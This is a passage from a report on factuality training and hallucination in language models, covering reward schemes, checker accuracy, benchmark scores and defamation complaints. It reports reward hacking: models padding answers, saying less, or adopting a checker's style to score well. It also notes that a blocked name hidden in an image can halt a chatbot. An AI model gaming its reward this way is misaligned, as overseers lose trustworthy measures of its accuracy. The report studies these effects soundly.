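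|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, with ten times the weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding detail but not relevance produced the highest accuracy scores and the least useful answers, because the model padded its answers with general statements that were easy to verify. The relevance bonus lowered precision by less than 2 points and brought the judge's preference back above 50%. Meta's researchers chose to reward precision and relevance in their main model. On biographies, that model's precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, so more than half of its claims still lacked support.

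A cruder reward removes the incentive for padding. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, gave an answer 1 point if a checker found no contradiction between the whole answer and a set of web pages, and 0 otherwise. Extra true statements then earn nothing. They compared this binary reward with VeriScore and with a language model that judged general quality:

| Reward used to train Qwen3-8B | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | Score on AlpacaEval, which estimates what users prefer | Average on ten tests of other abilities |
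|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| General quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

With the binary reward, biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA's short questions, the model abstained 55% of the time. Its correct answers fell from about 20% of all questions to 18%, and its wrong answers fell from 71% to 27%. When it had to guess, it was as accurate as before, so it had not forgotten the facts.

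Training for general quality made long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the quality judge's score by only 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 10. Crowdworkers in a study by Hosking and colleagues also gave factual errors little weight. Replacing people with a machine therefore doesn't help if the machine judges answers in the same way.

The binary reward can still encourage the model to say less, since an answer without claims contains no contradictions. In one test, the model gave short, uninformative answers until the penalty for moving away from the original model was tripled. Chen, Asai and colleagues also stopped training whenever the score on any test of other abilities had dropped by more than 10%. Two alternative rewards failed. When the reward was the share of claims that no page contradicted, the model made true but less relevant statements. When the checker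 gave marks from 0 to 10, the model adopted the writing style that the checker scored highly.

The choice of checker also affects how much a model says. In Wen, Lu and colleagues' experiment, the trained model reached its highest score on general-knowledge questions, 69.7%, when Vicuna served as its own checker, but it made only 4.2 correct statements per answer. With the larger Mixtral as the checker, it scored 65.5% and made 13.1 correct statements per answer.

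It is unclear how widely these gains hold. Luo and colleagues compared their own method with both the VeriScore and the binary reward. On their score, which counts detail as well as precision, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 61.5 to about 68 with either reward, but Qwen3-8B stayed within half a point of its original 65.6. Differences in the training questions or settings may explain why Qwen3-8B barely changed. Loss of detail can't easily explain it, because Chen, Asai and colleagues had found almost no loss of correct claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies.

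### How often the checkers are right

Most of these results come from one machine grading another. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did not have people validate their results, because of the cost. They acknowledge that their model may have adapted to VeriScore's quirks. They used different language models for the checks in training and in the final test, which guards against some of those quirks but not against errors the models share.

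Tian and colleagues did hire people. The evaluators received an answer by a Llama 1 model and the title of the relevant Wikipedia article, and counted the errors:

| Answers | Who checked | Correct before factuality training | Correct afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | People | 58.2% | 84.6% | 26 points |
| Biographies | Program | 66.9% | 92.1% | 25 points |
| Medical answers | People | 66.2% | 83.8% | 18 points |
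| Medical answers | Program | 53.4% | 80.6% | 27 points |

For biographies, the program was about 8 points too generous both before and after training, so it measured the improvement correctly. For medical answers, it was stricter than the evaluators, but much less so after training, so it overstated the improvement by about half. This may be because the model had learned to write claims that the program tended to accept. People still confirmed that most of the gain was real in both subjects.

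OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a language model with web access that fact-checks answers to prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations. It picks out the factual claims in each answer and looks for errors. People who independently judged the same claims agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the model tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did. The human labels were therefore not a reliable standard for judging the model, which fits what Hosking and colleagues found about crowdworkers.

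People judged only claims that the checker had extracted, so the comparison can't show what the checker overlooked. The agreement rate also doesn't show how many errors the people or the checker caught. If 90% of claims are true, a checker that approves everything is right 90% of the time but catches no errors.

OpenAI presents this checker as a way to measure errors and doesn't mention using it as a training reward, although it did use scores for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as a reward. The measurements at least show that the newer model did not become more accurate mainly by saying less. *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that gpt-5-thinking made 7.2 correct claims per answer, compared with 7.7 for the older o3, and that its share of incorrect claims was about a third of o3's.

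Agreement between two machines is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement with people. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's web search with a search of Wikipedia, and the two versions' counts correlated closely (0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones). This makes the Wikipedia version a good substitute for SAFE, but both could be wrong about the same claims.

### Claims that no source can settle

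The training experiments mostly avoided people about whom little is written. Tian et al. and Wen, Lu et al. used only subjects with Wikipedia pages, and Chen, Asai et al. dropped questions for which they found fewer than three web pages. Automatic checking therefore extended coverage mainly to topics for which human checkers also have good sources.

If developers did include private individuals, the result would depend on how the checker treats missing evidence. Suppose a chatbot again credits the journalist Craig Smith with an award he never won. VeriScore finds no support for the claim and lowers the score. The binary reward penalises only contradictions, and probably no web page states that Smith did not win that award, so the answer could earn the full reward. A model trained with the binary reward on poorly documented people might learn that it can invent facts about them without penalty.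 VeriScore would also penalise a true birthday that no website records, but that mistake is preferable for anyone who mainly wants to prevent false statements.

Tian and colleagues also tested a reward that needs no sources. A program turned each claim into a question, had the original Llama 1 model answer it 20 times, and scored the claim by the share of answers that matched the most common one. Llama 2 trained this way got 84.6% of its claims about people right and made 11.3 correct claims per biography, compared with 89.5% and 17.1 for the version that used Wikipedia. Developers could use this reward for claims about people with no web presence, but it rewards any falsehood that Llama 1 repeats consistently.

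A machine checker may leave out disputed matters when it lists the claims to verify. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which adapted SAFE to medical and legal cases, had a language model extract only facts that a search engine could verify. An answer's interpretation of a contested event could then go unchecked while its dates and names passed verification. Recent events are also hard to check. Chen, Asai and colleagues collected their web pages before training, so their checker had no evidence about later events. A live search helps only after someone has published a reliable account.

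Sources can also contain the same errors as the model. A model that learned the false claim that Gerhard Fischer invented the metal detector will repeat it, and a checker that consults his Wikipedia page may confirm it. The checker may also have learned the claim in pretraining. In Chen, Asai and colleagues' experiment, the checker was Qwen3-32B, a larger relative of the models in training. More checks of this kind would not remove an error that the model shares with the checker or its sources.

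Users sometimes know facts that aren't on any website, as Smith did when he read about his awards. OpenAI tests its GPT-5.6 models on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and measures both whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. Users' flags bring in some facts that a web search would miss, but only where a user noticed the error and reported it. OpenAI also warns that another of its automatic judges, which looks for fabricated facts in simulated conversations, has lower precision, so a larger share of its alarms are false.

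### Whether this still counts as human feedback

In these experiments, people choose the sources, write the checker's instructions and sometimes check a sample of its verdicts. Checking about 1,000 randomly chosen claims is enough to estimate how often the checker is right to within about 3 percentage points, and costs less than $120 at Min and colleagues' price. But training can move the model towards claims that the checker wrongly accepts, so people need to take a new sample from the trained model's answers, as Tian and colleagues did.

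If training on rewards from a search program doesn't count as RLHF, the shortage of human checks remains fundamental in Casper and colleagues' sense, although developers have a partial remedy. Kalai and colleagues, by contrast, treat ratings by an AI system as a variation on the usual training, and Sutskever expected trainers to work with AI tools that did most of the job. A checker can settle the same claims whether or not the method is called RLHF.

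People also still decide how many errors to accept in exchange for more detail. Meta's researchers set that balance through the weights in the reward. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, let the user set it by asking for a biography in which, say, 80% or 100% of the information is correct. To train Mistral-7B for this, they deleted the claims it was least confident about until an automatic check against Wikipedia showed that the rest met the target. When they asked the trained and original models for complete accuracy, 23.6% of the trained model's biographies achieved it and none of the original model's did.

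## Error rates and disputes in deployed systems

The company that releases a chatbot usually decides how readily the model should guess. Several public tests measure the result by counting wrong answers and abstentions separately. No trainer is likely to have checked most of the facts these tests cover.

### How the tests count errors

OpenAI's *Evaluations hub* lists SimpleQA and PersonQA as the company's tests for hallucination. SimpleQA has about 4,000 short-answer questions, and PersonQA asks for public facts about people. A third test, AA-Omniscience, comes from Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, an AI agent wrote the test's original 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources. They cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering.

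All three tests separate correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, but "hallucination rate" has two meanings. OpenAI divides wrong answers by all questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) divides them by the questions the model did not answer correctly, to measure how often it answers wrongly when it should have abstained. In the SimpleQA results that Kalai and colleagues published, o4-mini has a hallucination rate of 75% by OpenAI's method and 99% by Artificial Analysis'. For gpt-5-thinking-mini, the two rates are 26% and 33%.

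Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule with the threshold t set to 0.5, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever the answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

An invented example with 100 questions shows how accuracy and hallucination rate can rise together:

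| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate (Artificial Analysis) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 40 |
| Answers 10 more questions and gets 3 right | 63 | 27 | 10 | 73% | 36 |
| Learns 10 facts it used to abstain on | 70 | 20 | 10 | 67% | 50 |
| Abstains on 10 questions it used to get wrong | 60 | 10 | 30 | 25% | 50 |

The second model guesses more, so it gets a few more answers right but also makes more errors. The third makes as many errors as the original, but its hallucination rate still rises because there are fewer questions it can't answer. A higher rate therefore doesn't always mean users will see more false statements.

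### Models that answer more often

In OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, o1 answered 47% of PersonQA questions correctly and hallucinated on 16%. Its successor, o3, answered 59% correctly and hallucinated on 33%. OpenAI attributed both increases to o3 making more claims overall, which led to more correct claims and more false ones.

If both percentages are shares of all questions, as they are for SimpleQA, o1 gave no definite answer to 37% of them and o3 to only 8%. The share of attempted answers that were right fell from 75% to 64%, so o3 was guessing more, even if it had also learned more about people. The smaller o4-mini did worse than both, with 36% correct and 48% hallucinated.

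Anthropic's models showed the same pattern in 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy rose from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 67.2% for Claude Fable 5.1, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers rose from 22.0% to 23.8%. Correct answers rose by the same 1.8 points, so the net score did not change. These results are consistent with the newer model answering about 4 more questions in every 100 and getting half of them right.

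Anthropic describes a similar change in Claude Mythos 5.1, which abstains less often than Mythos 5 when it has to answer from memory. It gives more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score is slightly lower. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that another Claude model's hallucination rate rose to 50% because it tends to answer more often when unsure.

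### Models that abstain more often

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed in the opposite direction. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and accuracy 4 points higher. If Sol had answered half of the questions correctly, wrong answers would have made up 46% of its total and about 23% of Astra's. Only 4 points of that 23-point drop would have come from more correct answers, and the other 19 from Astra giving neither a wrong answer nor a right one.

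Google's models changed even more. The table compares several models on AA-Omniscience. The shares of wrong answers and some other entries are calculated from the published scores. Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1 of the test in October 2026, before GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 were released, so the newest OpenAI and Anthropic scores here are for earlier models.

| Model | Test version | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
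|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 1 | 53% | 41% | 6% | 88% | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

Rounding accounts for small mismatches. Version 1.1 drops questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores but not Fable 5.1's. Google therefore probably improved more than the comparison between its two Gemini models shows.

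Between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Carbon, the share of wrong answers fell by about 36 percentage points and the share of correct answers rose by about 6. Most of the drop in wrong answers came from abstaining more often. The 6-point rise may understate how much more Carbon learned, though, because a model that guesses less also gets fewer answers right by luck.

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Carbon, but it makes more than four times as many errors. Which is better depends on how much an error harms the user. Carbon leads on the net score, which subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a correct one. Fable 5.1 would lead if the penalty for an error were less than about half as large.

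Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the test, at 4%, but Artificial Analysis doesn't list it among the three models with the highest net scores. A model with so few errors can score below 46 only if it answers fewer than half of the questions correctly, so Argon evidently keeps its error rate low by abstaining often.

These are large gains since the test began. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus came first with a net score of 4.8, so even the best model was right only slightly more often than it was wrong. Claude led because of its low hallucination rate, while OpenAI's and xAI's models ranked where they did mainly because of their higher accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first a few days later. The Decoder reports that accuracy on the test rises strongly with a model's size, which suggests that larger models have stored more facts. Size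 doesn't explain why Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate model at the time, still gave a wrong answer 88% of the time when it lacked the right one.

Developers could have raised their scores by training on the questions. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps the rest private, and a model trained on the public questions should score higher on them than on the private ones. Across 86 models, the average net score was 0.2 points lower on the public ones. The gains therefore seem to extend to questions developers had never seen, although the facts behind those questions may well appear in the pretraining text.

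The questions come from authoritative sources, so they are a poor test of facts that hardly anyone has written about. ECLeKTic, a multilingual test, is better for this. It uses Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when Google collected them, and asks about them in that language and in others. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of one of Anthropic's system cards, reports that Claude Mythos Preview answered 12.1% of these questions wrongly and said it was unsure on 55.2%.

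### What web search changes

AA-Omniscience tests what a model can recall. Many chatbots can also search the web, add text from the results to the prompt, and base their answers on that text. If a web page gives Kalai's birthday, the model can copy the date even if it never learned it in pretraining and no trainer checked it. The task becomes more like summarising a document, where InstructGPT's made-up claims were easier to catch.

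Search can greatly improve factual accuracy. GPT-4o answered about 38% of SimpleQA's questions correctly from memory, and in March 2025 OpenAI reported 90% for a version adapted for web search. SimpleQA favours search because the people who wrote the questions had to support each answer with a web page. The result is therefore little evidence of how accurate the model would be about people whom no website describes.

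On real conversations, where people ask for more than single facts, models with access to search still differ widely. OpenAI measured this on ChatGPT prompts with browsing switched on:

| Model | Claims that were wrong | Answers with at least one major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
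| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

These figures imply about 1.1 wrong claims per answer for o3 and about 0.3 for gpt-5-thinking. Access to search alone can't explain the difference, since both models had it. A model also has to decide when to search, choose a reliable page and report what the page says.

A second chart, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, covers GPT-4o and six of the company's 2025 models, all without search. The models got between 0.8% and 5.9% of their claims wrong on questions about concepts, and between 3.7% and 37.7% wrong on Min and colleagues' biography prompts. Every model did worse on the biographies. The two charts use different prompts, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of search. But the second chart shows that a model's error rate on questions about people can be much higher than its average.

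Search can introduce its own errors when two people share a name. Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sued Microsoft in 2023 because its Bing search engine had merged him with Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had gone to prison for plotting to fight for the Taliban. Both men had web pages about them. A federal judge sent the case to arbitration in October 2024, so it produced no public ruling on who was responsible for the mistake.

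### Why the scores cannot isolate human feedback

Developers change many things between releases. A new model may be larger, reason for longer, and have been trained on different text and with rewards from automatic graders as well as human ratings. OpenAI's drop from 92% to 51% shows that a company can roughly halve a model's errors within one generation, but not whether human trainers contributed.

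Even a single score may reflect the output of more than one model. When Artificial Analysis ran its main set of tests on Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's service passed requests it flagged as risky to two older Claude models, which produced about 4% of the output. The results also vary slightly with the amount of reasoning a user pays for.

To measure what human feedback contributes, a developer would have to train two copies of the same base model that differ only in the human ratings and test both without search. Wen and colleagues came closer to this with small models when they compared answers before and after RLHF. Public test scores support the more modest conclusion that errors can become much rarer on questions no trainer has seen.

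### False statements about named people

A chatbot with a low average error rate can still describe individual people falsely. In 2023, Herb Lin, a cybersecurity scholar at Stanford University, asked ChatGPT about himself. *Errors From ChatGPT* (Lin, 2023) reproduces the conversation with his corrections. ChatGPT attributed views to him that he did hold, but supported them with congressional testimony he had never given and an article he had never written. It mentioned none of the four times he had testified since 2015.

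The false references looked convincing because parts of them were real. ChatGPT placed the article in a real issue of a journal, but the article does not appear on the pages cited. It gave a real Senate document number for the testimony, but the number belongs to a hearing on the safety of cosmetics. Lin admitted that he had to ask himself whether he had testified after all. A trainer who did not know what Lin had written or said would have had to look up every reference.

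In 2024, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this was true, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. In March 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority. It asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune its model to stop such errors.

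By then ChatGPT had begun searching the web for information about people, and noyb acknowledged that ChatGPT no longer called Holmen a murderer. OpenAI said the complaint concerned a version without search. noyb replied that the false information might still be in the model.

In an earlier complaint, filed in April 2024, noyb told Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for an unnamed public figure. OpenAI had refused his request to correct or erase the date. According to noyb, the company said it couldn't correct the data and could block answers about the date only by blocking everything else about him. The Austrian authority passed the complaint to its counterpart in Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base. In March 2025 the Irish authority said it was still handling the case.

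### What the accuracy principle requires

Both complaints rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which also applies in Norway. Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. A company must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct without delay any data that are inaccurate given the purposes for which it uses them. Article 16 gives each person the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected.

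Each person holds these rights individually. If a chatbot gives the right birthday for 99% of people, someone in the remaining 1% can still demand a correction, and the company can't respond by citing the chatbot's overall accuracy. A regulator could learn from auditing a sample how common such errors are, but not whether Holmen is among the people affected.

However, the principle doesn't require a chatbot to supply everyone's birthday. A model that answers "I don't know" when asked about Holmen makes no inaccurate statement about him. Better abstention would therefore give fewer people grounds for complaint, even though it adds no facts.

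The words "reasonable" and "purposes" leave room for argument. OpenAI could say that its models exist to produce likely text and that it warns users about mistakes. In May 2024, a task force of European data protection authorities observed that users are likely to take ChatGPT's answers about people as fact, and concluded that telling users about the system's limits is useful but not enough to meet the accuracy principle.

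Regulators have also disagreed about whether the inaccurate data are in the model itself. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model stores no personal data, so people's data rights apply only to a chatbot's inputs and outputs. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, said that some models do contain personal data and that regulators must judge each case. On Hamburg's view, blocking a false answer could be enough. If the model does contain the data, noyb has a stronger case for demanding that OpenAI change it.

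### Blocking a name

OpenAI has blocked individual names. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". They soon found the same behaviour with several other names, including:

- Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had said that he went to prison for bribery, when he had in fact helped to expose the scheme. He threatened to sue in 2023 and later dropped the matter.
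- Jonathan Turley, an American law professor. ChatGPT had invented an accusation of sexual harassment against him and cited a newspaper article that did not exist.
- Guido Scorza, a member of Italy's data protection authority, who said that he had asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from producing information about him.

OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it soon lifted that block.

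A name filter resembles the giant lookup table LeCun described, but sits outside the model. It works reliably for the names on the list but does nothing for anyone else. It also blocks true statements and affects everyone who shares a listed name. One user showed that a blocked name in faint print inside an image could make ChatGPT stop mid-conversation, so a website could use such a name to keep the chatbot from reading a page.

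The person affected also has to discover the error before anyone can add their name. Holmen found the error about him because he happened to ask a chatbot about himself. Someone who never uses a chatbot may not learn what an employer or a neighbour reads about them in its answers.

Meta tried a similar remedy after the activist Robby Starbuck complained in August 2024 that its chatbot, Meta AI, had falsely placed him at the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. According to his later lawsuit, Meta stopped the chatbot from writing about him, but its voice feature then repeated the accusation. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, apologised publicly and admitted that the company's fix had not dealt with the underlying problem.

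### Defamation cases

Starbuck sued Meta in Delaware in April 2025. They settled that August, and Starbuck agreed to advise the company on political bias in its AI. A settlement sets no precedent, so the case left open whether a company is liable when its chatbot invents an accusation.

A court in Georgia had ruled on a similar claim three months earlier. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI in 2023, after a journalist named Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit and it replied that Walters stood accused of embezzling money from a gun rights group. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. In May 2025 the court decided in favour of OpenAI without a trial, and gave several reasons, each of which would have been enough:

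- A reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had warned him that it couldn't open the link he gave it, OpenAI's terms warned of errors, and within about an hour and a half he had established that the accusation was false.
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless, or that it knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it, which the law requires when the claimant is a public figure.
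- Walters had suffered no loss, since Riehl never believed or published the accusation.

Walters argued that OpenAI was careless to release a product it knew would make mistakes. The court replied that this reasoning would make a developer liable no matter how careful it was, and it counted OpenAI's work to reduce errors in general in the company's favor. Under the GDPR, that work would count towards the "reasonable steps" the law requires, but OpenAI would still owe Walters a correction.

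The ruling depends heavily on the reader having checked. In his second lawsuit, filed against Google in October 2025, Starbuck alleged that the company's models tied him to invented accusations of sexual assault and cited sources that didn't exist. He asked for at least $15 million. Google replied that most of the claims concerned its old Bard chatbot and that it had dealt with them in 2023. In November 2025 it asked the Delaware court to dismiss the case.

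The Minnesota solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google in 2025 over a claim in an AI summary, shown above ordinary search results, that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies, but not this one. Wolf River says that customers believed the summary and cancelled contracts, which would give it the evidence of harm that Walters lacked.
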